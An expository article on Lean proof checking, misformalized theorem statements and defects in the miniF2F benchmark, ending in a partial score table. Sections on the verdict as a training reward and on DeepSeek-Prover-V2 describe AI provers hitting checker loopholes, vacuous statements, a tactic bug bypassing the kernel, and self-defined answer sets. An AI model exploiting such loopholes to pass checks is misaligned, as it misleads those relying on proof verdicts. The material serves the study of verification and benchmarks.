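# Wrong Formal Statements and Proof-Checker Loopholes in Automated Theorem Proving

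## How a proof assistant reaches its verdict

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematics in a formal language and checking it. The user types a theorem and its proof as code, and a small program inside the assistant, called the kernel, checks every step and accepts or rejects the proof. Proof assistants are appealing partly because refereeing a long proof line by line is hard work, and errors get through. *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs* (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026), an introduction for control engineers, mentions two well-known successes. Hales and colleagues verified the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing in the proof assistants HOL Light and Isabelle. Mathematicians also formalized the proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a result in combinatorics, in the proof assistant Lean within weeks of its announcement.

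In automated theorem proving, a machine both finds and checks the proof, and language models now do a growing share of the finding. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated proof, formalized in Lean, that solutions of a forced form of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can blow up in finite time. Nobody had independently reviewed the result when Mejari and colleagues wrote about it, so outsiders had little to rely on except the checker's verdict. Such a verdict can be wrong, or it can be right about a different statement from the one readers think was proved. To understand how, readers need to know what the kernel receives and what it compares.

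### From typed text to a proof term

Lean 4, the current version of Lean, gives every expression a type. For example, a real number ρ has the type ℝ, written ρ : ℝ. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type, so h : ρ < 1 means that h is a proof that ρ is less than 1. *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of a Lean tutorial, gives two ways to read this, and in one of them a false statement is a type with no objects. A proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q, and a proof of "p and q" is a pair containing a proof of each. Lean can therefore check a proof mechanically, by checking that the object has the type its author claims.

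Here is a very small theorem with its proof:

```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  exact h.right
  exact h.left
```

Prop is the type of statements, and ∧ means "and". The first line means that for any statements p and q, and any proof h that both hold, q and p both hold. Everything before the := is the formal statement, and the rest is the proof.

Lean first parses the text into a syntax tree. The elaborator then turns the tree into the full expressions that the kernel checks. The Lean community's *Overview* describes this step as inferring whatever the user left implicit. Here, h.right is shorthand for And.right h, and And.right also takes p and q as arguments, which nobody typed. *Formally Solving Answer-Construction Problems in Lean* (2025) divides what the elaborator inserts into implicit arguments, such as types, and instance arguments, which determine,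 for example, which operation a symbol like + stands for. In the statement 0 < 1 − ρ, the elaborator must infer that 1 is a real number and that the minus sign is subtraction of reals. These inferences therefore affect what a theorem means as well as how its proof runs.

The word "by" begins a proof written with tactics, which are commands that each build part of a proof. Lean first displays one goal as a list of assumptions (p, q and h), then the symbol ⊢, then what remains to prove, q ∧ p. The command apply And.intro uses the rule that builds a proof of a conjunction from proofs of its two halves, so it replaces the goal with two smaller ones, q and p. The right half of h is a proof of q, so exact h.right closes the first goal. The command exact h.left closes the second, and Lean reports that no goals remain.

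That report is not yet the verdict. Lean's *Tactics*, another tutorial chapter, defines tactics as instructions for constructing a proof term, an expression in Lean's core language that is itself the proof. For this theorem the term is:

```
fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

It is a function that takes p, q and h and returns the pair in the opposite order. A user could have typed it directly, without tactics. Lecture notes from a VIASM (2026) mini-course in Hanoi give both a term version and a tactic version of this theorem and show that the tactics build the same term.

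### The kernel's yes or no

The kernel receives a name (swap), a type (the statement) and a value (the proof term). *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide for people who want to write their own checker, lists the checks that follow. The kernel first confirms that no earlier declaration has the same name, that the declared type really is a type, and that the type contains no loose variables. In the decisive step, it works out the value's type and tests whether that type is definitionally equal to the declared one, meaning that the logic's computation rules make the two expressions the same.

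For swap, h has type p ∧ q, so And.right h has type q and And.left h has type p. Applying And.intro to those two gives a term of type q ∧ p. The whole term is a function from any p, any q and any proof of p ∧ q to a proof of q ∧ p. This matches the first line of the theorem, so the kernel accepts it. If a faulty tactic had combined the two proofs in their original order, the kernel would have computed the type p ∧ q, failed to match it with q ∧ p, and rejected the declaration.

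Users therefore don't have to trust tactics. Mejari and colleagues prove that ρ < 1 implies 0 < 1 − ρ with a single tactic, linarith, which handles goals that follow from linear inequalities. Nobody has to audit linarith's code to believe the result, because linarith must produce a term that the kernel checks. The same applies when a language model writes the proof. Lecture notes from MIT group tactics, automation and model-written code under the label "untrusted search".

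The kernel can be small because the hard inference happens before it runs. According to *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of Lean's reference manual, the elaborator first fills in missing arguments and rewrites recursive functions into a primitive form. The official kernel is written in C++, and other developers have written independent versions in Rust and in Lean.

### Mathlib, sorry and the standard axioms

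Most interesting proofs build on earlier results. A Lean proof can use results from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematical definitions and theorems, much as a paper cites a textbook. For example, the inequality above also follows from the Mathlib lemma sub_pos, by which 0 < a − b holds exactly when b < a. The kernel checks library proofs like any others, but Mathlib depends on human review for its definitions, which determine the meaning of every statement built on them. Reviewers also keep out unwanted assumptions. Yury Kudryashov, a Mathlib reviewer, wrote on the Lean Zulip (2025), the community's chat forum, that reviewers would decline any contribution that declares an axiom, and that this works well as long as nobody tries to fool them.

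An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare one, and the kernel cannot check whether it is true. The kernel checks only that a proof is valid given the declared axioms. For example, a user who declares an axiom of type False, the statement with no proof, can then prove 1 = 0, and the kernel will accept that proof.

The placeholder sorry relies on this. It closes any goal, so that a user can leave a gap and come back later. Behind it stands an axiom called sorryAx, which supplies an object of any type whatever, so a term that contains it passes the type check. Lean prints a warning where the placeholder occurs. A theorem further on that merely uses the unfinished result still gets the blue double check marks that Lean's editor shows beside proved theorems. The command #print axioms exposes the gap, because it lists every axiom on which a theorem depends, directly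 or through other theorems. For finished mathematics the list should contain at most three names:

- propext (propositional extensionality) makes equivalent statements equal: from a ↔ b it gives a = b.
- Classical.choice produces an element of a type from the bare fact that the type is not empty. It implies the law of excluded middle, that every statement is either true or false, as course notes from Lean Forward record.
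- Quot.sound concerns quotients, which treat related objects as one. If a relation r holds between a and b, their images in the quotient are equal. Mathematicians use quotients to construct the integers and the reals.

Lean's *Axioms* describes these three as known to be consistent. The other built-in axioms, except sorryAx, record that a proof relied on compiled evaluation, which means running compiled code and accepting its output.

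### Proofs that someone else can check

This design follows the "de Bruijn criterion", named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. Henk Barendregt coined the term in 1997, as pqnelson notes. The criterion requires a proof assistant to record its proofs in full, in a formalism simple enough for a small separate program to check them. Someone who distrusts the assistant, its tactics and the author of the proof can then write a checker and run it on the recorded proof. Lean meets the criterion because a tool exports the declarations in the kernel's own language to a file that an outside program can read.

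An older alternative is to keep theorems and discard their proofs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that Robin Milner built such a system in the 1970s because he was short of computer memory. Milner made "theorem" a protected data type that only the inference rules could construct, so any theorem in memory must have had a proof. Isabelle and HOL Light descend from that system. According to Paulson, the drawback is that sceptics have to trust the kernel, because the basic architecture leaves no record for anyone else to check.

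Independent checking shrinks the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for an accepted proof to be valid, but never eliminates it. ammkrn relays a list of what users still have to trust from Mario Carneiro, who wrote a standard account of Lean's type theory. They trust that the logic is sound, that the elaborator turned the typed text into the intended expression, and that the hardware and operating system worked properly. Users of an outside checker must also trust its author and its compiler. Running several checkers helps because a false proof would have to pass all of them.

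ammkrn also attaches a condition that short introductions tend to leave out. The claim that tactics need no trust holds for proofs that someone exports and checks outside Lean. Anyone who stays inside is also trusting the parser, the elaborator and the rest of the program around the kernel.

### The verdict as a reward

The verdict also serves as a training signal for AI provers. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes a typical setup. A language model receives a theorem statement and writes a proof in Lean. The proof scores 1 if it passes the Lean verifier and 0 otherwise, and training makes high-scoring output more likely. The method also scores individual tactics, counting a tactic as locally sound if it does not appear in Lean's error log. Training on large numbers of proofs is practical because no human has to grade them.

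After training, a prover can use the same verdict to search for a proof. It generates candidates, submits each one, and stops at the first that passes. Both uses depend on the checker accepting valid proofs and nothing else. If the checker has a loophole, submitting more candidates makes hitting it more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in 100,000 passes through a loophole. A mathematician who submits ten proofs will almost certainly never notice it. A search that submits 100,000 independent candidates has about a 63% chance of hitting it at least once, and will report a success. Training makes the problem worse because a proof that uses the loophole gets the same score of 1 as a real proof, so the model learns to produce more like it. When the statement is false or too hard for the model, using the loophole may be the only way to receive that score.

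None of this requires intent from the model, and it makes unusual demands on software whose developers mostly had cooperative users in mind. One commenter on the forum post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* thought that Lean seemed to be the favourite for this kind of training, and that proof assistants still needed a lot of work to be well suited to it.

### Honest and malicious proofs

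The Lean reference manual's chapter on validating proofs distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An attempt is honest when its goal is a valid proof. It may contain mistakes, and so may the tactics it uses, but it contains no code whose only purpose is to get around the system. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the machine. The manual places "un-reviewed AI-generated proofs and programs" in the malicious category.

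Mejari and colleagues tell their readers that an AI agent need not be trusted because the kernel checks every step. This applies to proof terms, which are inert, so their origin makes no difference once a sound kernel has them. But a model submits a source file, and Lean runs code from that file before the kernel receives any term. Lean's developers warn that tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run, and that a hostile file can compromise the system so thoroughly that no later check can be trusted. They accordingly recommend several levels of checking. The check marks in the editor are enough for everyday work, the list of axioms catches unfinished or assumed steps, and the strictest level, Comparator, checks an untrusted proof against a trusted copy of the statement.

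Even for a trivial theorem like swap, a verdict can go wrong in four places. One is the statement, which may not express what its author meant. Writing in 2022, when people did most of the formalizing by hand, Paulson ranked this as the most important worry about a fully checked proof. He thought it less pressing in pure mathematics, where the definitions already exist, than in models of real systems. Another is the set of added assumptions, since a proof that relies on sorryAx or a user-added axiom passes the same type check as one that doesn't.

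The path to the kernel is another weak point. Course notes for Brown CS1715's *A Look Under the Hood* state that the elaborator must submit every new declaration to the kernel for inspection, but Lean's developers acknowledge that a badly written program inside Lean can take convoluted steps to add declarations the kernel hasn't checked. The kernel is also a program, and a single bug in it could be enough to get a proof of False accepted.

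## How a formal statement comes to say something else

The kernel checks a proof against a formal statement. It has no access to the textbook exercise or conjecture behind that statement, so it cannot detect a mistake in the translation. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper on a public collection of research problems written in Lean, defines a misformalization as a formal statement that does not faithfully capture the intended mathematical one. Contributors to the collection have fixed 291 misformalizations. In 252 of them, the source text was accurate and explicit, and the error arose in the translation to Lean.

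### Default values

Ordinary mathematics gives 1/0 no value. In Lean it equals 0. A Lean function must return something for every input of its declared type, and division accepts any two real numbers, so Mathlib fills the gap with a default value. This changes the meaning of a harmless-looking statement:

```
theorem recip (x : ℝ) : 1 / x ≠ 0
```

A mathematician reads "1/x ≠ 0 for every real x" as saying that no number has reciprocal 0, and excludes x = 0 without saying so. Lean includes x = 0 and defines 1/0 as 0, so the statement becomes 0 ≠ 0 in that case and the theorem is false. The opposite claim, that some real number has reciprocal 0, is therefore true in Lean, although it is false in ordinary mathematics.

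Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean cuts their subtraction off at zero. Lean's *Natural numbers*, a page from an older edition of the documentation, gives 5 − 10 = 0 for naturals and −5 for integers. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, an audit of Lean problem sets, include an exercise that goes wrong this way. It asks on which day t, from 1 to 6, the quantity t² − 12t + 180 equals 160:

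```
theorem find_day (t : ℕ) (h : 1 ≤ t ∧ t ≤ 6) :
    t^2 - 12*t + 180 = 160 ↔ t = 2
```

On paper, the equation has roots 2 and 10, and the answer is 2. For every allowed t, 12t is larger than t², so Lean's natural-number subtraction gives 0 and the left side is always 180. The equation therefore never holds, and the statement fails at t = 2.

Division of natural numbers rounds down. Another exercise in the audit asks for the smallest n with 1/2 < n/9:

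```
theorem least_n : IsLeast {n : ℕ | 1 / 2 < n / 9} 5
```

The intended answer, 5, is correct for fractions. But Lean computes 1/2 as 0, and n/9 as 0 until n reaches 9, so the smallest n is 9 and the theorem is false. Lean also rounds integer division, choosing the quotient that leaves a non-negative remainder, so −7/2 is −4. The audit describes integer division as rounding toward zero, which would give −3.

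Mathlib sets the square root of a negative number to 0, so "if √x = 0 then x = 0" fails at x = −1. The logarithm follows a different rule:

```
theorem log_pos (x : ℝ) : 0 < Real.log x ↔ 1 < x
```

The school fact that the logarithm of x is positive exactly when x is greater than 1 becomes false when stated in Mathlib for all real x, because Mathlib gives a negative number the logarithm of its absolute value. The logarithm of −2 is therefore log 2, which is positive. Even specialists misremember these values. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the logarithm as 0 for every x ≤ 0, which is right at 0 but wrong at −2.

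Default values can also hide inside notation. Floris van Doorn gave an example in Voss's *Documenting lean pitfalls* (2025), the forum thread behind the Lean community's page of common traps:

```
example : (⨆ (x : ℝ) (_ : x < -3), x) = 0
```

The expression looks like the supremum, or least upper bound, of the numbers below −3, which is −3. Lean treats it as two nested suprema, and the inner one ranges over proofs that x < −3. For x = −5 such a proof exists, so the inner supremum is −5. For x = 37 there is no proof, so the inner supremum is 0, the default value for the supremum of an empty set of reals. The outer supremum is taken over all these values, including the zeros, so it is 0.

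### What total functions buy

Lean gives division a value for every input, making it a total function, by setting 1/0 = 0. This does not make Lean inconsistent, though newcomers often find it alarming. Paulson (2021), in *Undefined values, or what do we get when we divide by zero?*, points out that the definition is conservative, meaning that it lets one prove nothing new about statements that don't mention division. At worst, the symbol / stands for a slightly unusual but well-defined operation. The familiar argument from 1/0 = 0 to 1 = 0 multiplies both sides by zero and cancels, but it fails because the cancellation law still requires a non-zero divisor.

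In return, many laws need no conditions. The law (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z holds for every z, because both sides are 0 when z is 0. A user can apply it during a long calculation without first proving z ≠ 0. Mathlib's change-of-variables formula for integrals likewise needs no check that the function is integrable, because both sides are 0 if it isn't.

The alternatives also have drawbacks. In the proof assistant Agda, division requires a proof that the denominator is non-zero (Mulligan, 2015, *Adventures in Formalization 4*), although Agda tries to find that proof itself. PVS, another proof assistant, has a type of non-zero reals and generates side conditions that the user must prove, even to state a theorem. "Free" logics let users reason about whether a term is defined, but then x = x can fail, which Paulson finds less natural than a default value. A language can also make the difference of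 two natural numbers an integer, but *Subtracting natural numbers* (byorgey, 2023) describes how this baffles students. The usual recursive definition of the factorial calls itself on n − 1, which is now an integer instead of a natural number, so the program doesn't typecheck even though it would run correctly.

Other proof assistants use the same convention as Lean. Rocq's library includes a proof that a/0 = 0 for integers. In *Division and Mod by 0*, Tiwari asked why it didn't require a non-zero divisor. A respondent shared the discomfort but defended having lemmas that apply to all values. Wayne, in *divide by zero*, accepts the convention for theorem provers but warns that this doesn't make it good for programming languages.

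The convention works best where people prove what they state. If a library author forgets the condition x ≠ 0 where it matters, the proof gets stuck and the author notices. The statements in a problem set may not have been proved yet, so the same omission can stay there for years. Joseph Myers, who formalizes olympiad problems, described his remedy in Rute's *ProverBench* (2025), a thread on the Lean Zulip. If a hypothesis contains a division, he adds a hypothesis that the divisor is non-zero. If the conclusion contains a division, he requires the solver to prove that the divisor is non-zero as well. He may omit either condition when it is obvious.

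### Zero and the types of numbers

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, while many textbooks start at 1. Fermat's Last Theorem shows the difference:

```
theorem fermat (x y z n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) : x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The intended theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem, concerns positive integers. This version also allows x = 0, so 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample.

Counting from 0 also shifts indices. Lean's type Fin n contains the numbers 0 to n − 1, while a textbook sum usually runs from 1 to n. Suppose an inequality contains the terms j·a² and b²/j, and a formalizer copies the formula but lets j start at 0. At j = 0, j·a² is 0, and b²/j is also 0 because Lean defines division by 0 as 0. If each sum has only one term, the right side is 0 for all a and b, and the inequality can fail. Addition in Fin n also wraps around, so 2 + 2 = 1 in Fin 3.

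Number types cause trouble because Lean often infers them. In this example the writer has declared 11 to be real and not thought about the exponent:

```
example : (11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4) = 1
```

Lean accepts a proof of this. The writer meant the fourth root of 11, about 1.82, but Lean treats 1 and 4 as natural numbers, rounds 1/4 down to 0, and computes 11⁰. *Formal Conjectures* gives a similar trap, 1 / 2 * 2, which equals 0 in the naturals and 1 in the rationals.

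A coercion, which converts a number from one type to another, can change a statement's meaning if it is applied too late. If a and b are naturals, ((a - b : ℕ) : ℤ) subtracts first and then converts the result to an integer, so a = 3 and b = 5 give 0. The expression (a : ℤ) - (b : ℤ) converts first and gives −2. Lean's display can also hide a difference in type. In Voss's thread, Sabbir Rahman showed a hypothesis and a goal that both appeared as y ^ 3 = 10, although one 3 was a real number and the other a natural number.

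### Quantifiers, brackets and undeclared variables

Swapping "for all" and "there exists" keeps every symbol and changes the claim:

```
theorem bigger : ∃ m : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n < m
```

Swapping the quantifiers in a Lean statement can change its meaning. "Every number has a larger one" is ∀ n, ∃ m, n < m. The swapped version, ∃ m, ∀ n, n < m, requires a single number larger than every number, including itself. The swap can also be hard to see. One graph problem in *Formal Conjectures* asks whether a graph with certain properties exists. An early version fixed the set of vertices before the "there exists", so it required such a graph on every set of vertices, including sets too small for one.

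A misplaced bracket caused an odder error in the same collection. A problem asks whether the limsup of f(n)/n is infinite, where the limsup is the largest value that the sequence keeps approaching. The first of these lines was the Lean version, slightly simplified, and the second is the correction:

```
atTop.limsup (fun n => f n / n = ⊤)
atTop.limsup (fun n => f n / n) = ⊤
```

The symbol ⊤ stands for infinity. In the first line the equation is inside the bracket, so Lean takes the limsup of a sequence of statements. Lean allows this because it orders statements, with false below true. The result means f(n)/n equals infinity for infinitely many n, which is impossible when every f(n) is finite.

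Lean also has an option, autoImplicit, that declares unknown names automatically. Alex Meiburg found its effect in this theorem:

```
theorem deriv_at_e : deriv (fun x => Real.exp x) e = Real.exp e
```

The writer meant e to be the constant 2.718…, but nothing in the file defined it, so Lean treated it as an arbitrary real number. Meiburg called the theorem correct "by accident", because the formula holds at every point. A similar error made the formal statement of a number-theory problem in Rute's thread false. Its hypothesis introduced a number z, but its conclusion mentioned z outside the scope of that hypothesis, so Lean treated the second z as any positive integer. Niels Voss posted a short disproof.

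### Missing and extra hypotheses

Human readers supply conditions that Lean doesn't:

```
theorem cancel (a b c : ℤ) (h : a * b = a * c) : b = c
```

The intended rule is that if ab = ac and a ≠ 0, then b = c. Without the condition a ≠ 0, the rule is false, since a = 0, b = 1, c = 2 gives ab = ac but not b = c. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe a competition problem with the same defect. The problem is to prove that 997 points in the plane have at least 1,991 midpoints. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be distinct, so it was false, because if all the points coincide there is only one midpoint.

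However, a missing hypothesis doesn't always make a statement false. The audit also lists the theorem that, for a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V, some subspace U meets the null space of T only at 0 and has the same image under T as V. The Lean version omits "finite-dimensional", which the audit calls essential. But the axiom of choice guarantees such a U for any vector space V, so the Lean theorem is true and more general than the exercise.

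An extra hypothesis can make a hard problem easy. Goldbach's conjecture, open since 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Here is a version with one condition too many:

```
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (hn : 2 < n) (he : Even n) (h : (n - 3).Prime) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p + q = n
```

The last hypothesis makes n − 3 prime, so 3 and n − 3 are the two primes and the proof takes a line. A conclusion that asks for too little has the same effect:

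```
theorem approx (α : ℝ) : ∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℤ,
    0 < q ∧ |α - (p : ℝ) / q| < 1 / (q : ℝ)^2
```

The writer wanted infinitely many pairs (p, q) with p/q close to α, one for each n. But n doesn't appear in the condition, so the same pair can work for every n. One such pair is q = 1 and p equal to α rounded down.

### Wrong definitions

A statement can be a perfect translation, word for word, and still fail because one of its words has the wrong definition. *Formal Conjectures* once contained this definition of a polynomial whose coefficients are all odd:

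```
def HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

The definition requires every coefficient to be odd and was meant to describe polynomials such as 3x² + x − 5. But in Mathlib, a polynomial has a coefficient for every power of x, and those above the degree are 0. Since 0 is even, no polynomial satisfies the definition. The corrected version checks only the coefficients up to the degree.

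Another definition concerned groups of polynomial growth. The growth function of a group counts the elements that can be written as products of at most n generators, and the definition required this count to be at most C·nᵈ for some constants C and d and every n, including n = 0. At n = 0 the count is 1, for the identity element, but C·0ᵈ is 0 unless d = 0. So d must be 0, which makes the bound a constant, and only finite groups qualify. By Gromov's theorem, a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it is virtually nilpotent, meaning that it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index. Under the faulty definition, one direction of the theorem is trivial, because every finite group is virtually nilpotent, and the other is false, because the group of integers is nilpotent and infinite.

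A correct library definition can also mislead. Mathlib's Partition, applied to subgroups, requires that the parts together generate the whole group. A contributor used it for a problem whose parts had to cover the group as a union of sets, which is a stronger condition. For example, the even integers and the multiples of 3 together generate all the integers, but neither set contains 1.

### Vacuous truth

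An implication "if H then C" fails only when H holds and C doesn't, so if H can never hold, the implication is true whatever C is. Logicians call such an implication vacuously true. In Lean, a proof of the implication is a function that takes a proof of H and returns a proof of C. If H has no proofs, the function never has to return anything.

A theorem with several hypotheses is vacuous if they can't all hold at once, even if each looks reasonable. Suppose someone wants to state a fact about the minimal period N of a sequence f, the smallest step after which f repeats. Two natural hypotheses are that N is positive and that no smaller number is a period:

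```
theorem min_period (f : ℕ → ℕ) (N : ℕ) (P : Prop) (h1 : 0 < N)
    (h2 : ∀ m < N, ¬ ∀ x, f (x + m) = f x) : P := by
  have h3 : ¬ ∀ x, f (x + 0) = f x := h2 0 h1
  have h4 : ∀ x, f (x + 0) = f x := fun x => rfl
  exact False.elim (h3 h4)
```

The conclusion P can be any statement. By h1, 0 is less than N, so h2 applies to m = 0 and gives h3, that 0 is not a period of f. But x + 0 is x, so f(x + 0) = f(x) for every x, and therefore 0 is a period of f, which is h4. Lean treats "not A" as "A implies False", so applying h3 to h4 produces a proof of False. The rule False.elim turns a proof of False into a proof of any statement, so the same three lines would work if P were Fermat's Last Theorem or 2 + 2 = 5.

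The kernel is correct to accept the proof, because the hypotheses do imply P. Contradictory hypotheses imply any statement, and these contradict each other because the writer forgot that 0 counts as a number smaller than N. Requiring 0 < m in h2 fixes the statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this error in a Lean version of an olympiad problem about periodic words.

A single hypothesis can also be contradictory. One exercise in the audit assumes that the sum of a(d) over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ, and the Lean version assumes this for every natural n. Mathlib assigns 0 an empty set of divisors, so at n = 0 the assumption becomes 0 = 1. Other statements have hypotheses that contradict each other in almost every case. One assumes that the numbers a₀ to aₙ strictly increase and that aₙ = a₀. This is impossible for n ≥ 1, so the only case left to prove is the trivial one, n = 0, where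 there is just one number.

### What a prover's success or failure reveals

These errors lead to four outcomes, and a prover's result is informative about them to very different degrees.

Some statements end up false, like the Fermat example with zero allowed. A false statement has no proof, so a prover fails on it unless the checker has a loophole, but provers also fail on true theorems that are too hard. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran two provers on 20 unprovable statements, and neither solved any. After the team corrected the statements, one prover solved 3 and the other solved 2, so most of the failures would have happened even with correct statements. A proof of the negation shows that a statement is false, so it is worth asking a prover for one.

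A vacuous statement has contradictory hypotheses, so it can be proved whatever its conclusion, and the checker accepts the proof like any other. The proof itself reveals the problem because it derives False from the hypotheses without using the conclusion. A sharper test is to try to prove the statement with its conclusion negated, which is also possible if the hypotheses are contradictory. Failing to find that proof doesn't rule out vacuity, because a prover can miss the contradiction. In one theorem, the faulty exponent 1/4 turned a hypothesis into 1 = 1/5. According to Thomas Zhu in Rute's thread, the AI system DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved the theorem from this contradiction, but another system, Kimina-Prover, never found it.

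When the formal statement is true but easier than the original problem, the proof is again valid but misleading. The warning sign is a proof much shorter than the original problem should need, as with 3 and n − 3 for Goldbach's conjecture. Only someone who knows how hard the original is will find this suspicious, so a five-line proof of a textbook exercise goes unnoticed.

The remaining statements are true but make a different claim from their source. If a formalizer writes "differentiable" where the source has "continuous", the result may still be a worthwhile theorem of similar difficulty. Neither a proof nor a failed attempt reveals the error, because the proof takes real work and the failure may only mean that the problem is hard. Such errors may well be common. In an audit of 100 statements, *Formal Conjectures* identified 14 unfaithful ones and treats that number as a lower bound. Four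 were unprovable and three were weaker than intended. The other seven differed in meaning from the originals but were still valid problems, at least as hard as the originals. Finding an error of that kind requires comparing the Lean text with its source.

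## Defects in benchmark statements and their effect on scores

A benchmark for theorem provers is a collection of formal statements, and a prover's score is the share of them it proves. A false statement lowers every prover's score because it can't be proved, while a vacuous or weakened one raises scores because it is easier to prove than the intended problem. miniF2F, which Kunhao Zheng, Jesse Michael Han and Stanislas Polu published in 2021, has been the main benchmark for several years. Its 488 problems come from textbooks and from competitions such as the American AMC and AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). They are split evenly into a test set and a validation set, and developers often use the validation set for training.

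### How miniF2F split into versions

miniF2F's Lean statements were in Lean 3. Lean 4 has a different syntax, so the problems had to move, and several groups moved or repaired them separately. Kaiyu Yang maintains one Lean 4 port. A fork by Google DeepMind, also called *MiniF2F*, used a translation program named mathport, then removed every statement known to be false and strengthened many that were weaker than the English. DeepMind evaluated its prover AlphaProof on that fork. The company Harmonic made its own corrections, and so did the team behind Kimina-Prover.

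The versions differ by more than typing errors. For IMO 1962 Problem 2, an older version assumes that √(3 − x) − √(x + 1) is greater than 1/2, and the bound to prove is x < 1 − √31/8. Harmonic's version takes the square root of the whole difference, which changes the bound to 1 − √127/32. Each bound is correct for its own assumption, so two provers credited with solving this problem may have proved different theorems.

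Corrections in one version often didn't reach the others. Harmonic's version had cleaner statements, but it also changed which problems were in the test set. According to Rute, nobody wanted to adopt those statements because the new scores wouldn't be comparable with those in earlier papers. Ammanamanchi and colleagues add that papers often don't name the version they used.

The problem mathd_algebra_275 shows how an error could survive this. It asks for the value of (⁴√11)^(6x+2), given that (⁴√11)^(3x−3) = 1/5. If y is the fourth root of 11, then y^(6x+2) is the square of y^(3x−3) times y⁸, which is 1/25 times 121. The Kimina version stated this as follows until May 2025:

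```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

This is the theorem mentioned earlier, in which the exponent `1 / 4` rounds down to 0 and turns the hypothesis `h` into 1 = 1/5. The conclusion becomes 1 = 121/25, which is also false, but the theorem is vacuously true because `h` is false. Thomas Zhu showed in Rute's thread that the single command `norm_num at h` proves the theorem by simplifying the numbers in `h` and finding the contradiction.

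The proof Zhu reported from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, began by changing the goal to False. Harmonic had already fixed the statement, and Mert Ünsal of the Kimina team had thought his version included all of Harmonic's fixes. He merged Zhu's correction the same day.

Zhu suspected that the model "may have learned to recognize and exploit some formalization errors" during training. One proof is thin evidence for that. Simplifying the hypotheses is a routine opening move, and here it finishes the proof at once, so a prover could succeed without any learned habit of looking for contradictions. The effect on the score is also tiny, because one problem out of 244 is worth 0.4 percentage points. (The same model also benefited from a bug in the tactic apply?, which let proofs bypass the kernel.)

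### The miniF2F-v2 corrections

Isolated reports like Zhu's don't show how common such errors are. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, checked all 488 problems by hand, changed more than 300 Lean statements and released the result as miniF2F-v2.

They found 16 unprovable statements, 13 of them in the test set. One is that r³ + 1/r³ = 5778 for every real number r with r^(1/3) + 1/r^(1/3) = 3. This is true for the cube root taught at school. But Mathlib defines powers of negative numbers by a formula from complex analysis, under which (−8)^(1/3) is 1 instead of −2. Some negative r therefore satisfies the hypothesis, and the statement is false for that r because r³ + 1/r³ is negative.

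Statements that were too easy were much more common. The study classes 88 as simplified and 81 as excessively simplified. For example, one AMC problem is to find the maximum of A·M·C + A·M + M·C + A·C when the non-negative integers A, M and C add up to 12. The answer is 112, but the miniF2F statement required only a proof that the expression never exceeds 112, not that it can equal 112.

Other teams found similar faults. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) compared miniF2F's IMO problems with those in another collection and found at least three whose formal statements were weaker than the English or didn't match it. Cao, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving DSP for Advanced Theorem Proving in the Era of Reasoning Models*, found eight wrong statements by investigating odd behaviour in their prover.

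Not all of the 300 changes repaired mistakes. An AIME problem about a sum of three fractions included hypotheses that the denominators weren't zero. Ospanov and colleagues deleted them because the original problem doesn't state them and the theorem holds without them. By contrast, Joseph Myers's convention for olympiad problems, described earlier, is to add such hypotheses.

Deleting them makes the Lean problem harder than the one on paper. Deming Xu gave an example in Rute's thread, an AMC equation with nested fractions:

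```
theorem amc12b_2021_p3 (x : ℝ)
    (h₀ : 2 + 1 / (1 + 1 / (2 + 2 / (3 + x))) = 144 / 53) :
    x = 3 / 4
```

On paper, one clears the denominators and solves for x. Lean allows a denominator to be 0, which happens at x = −3, −4 and −11/3, so the proof must first rule out these values. The theorem is true, but Xu couldn't get the DeepSeek model to prove it. Statements like this lower scores even though they contain no errors.

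miniF2F-v2 comes in two forms. The simplified form, v2s, keeps the answer in the theorem, as miniF2F did. The competition form, v2c, takes it out, so that the prover must choose among the multiple-choice options or supply the answer itself. The corrections have slips of their own. For one AMC problem about logarithms, the Lean text that Ospanov and colleagues print for v2c offers the options 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32, while the real options include 0, 1 and log₂ 5. The correct answer, 2, is on both lists, so the theorem is still provable.

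Letting the prover supply the answer also creates a loophole. One IMO problem asks for all pairs (x, y) of positive integers with x^(y²) = y^x, and in v2c the prover has to define the set of solutions. If it defines the set as "all pairs that satisfy the equation", the theorem becomes true by definition. *h1* (2026), a paper on a recent prover, warns about editable answers of this kind and doesn't count such outputs as solutions.

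### Lower scores, same order

The study gave five provers the Lean statements of all three versions, with 32 attempts per problem. On the test set they solved these percentages:

| Prover | Original | v2s | v2c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 82.0 | 74.2 | 72.5 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 73.4 | 68.1 | 64.4 |
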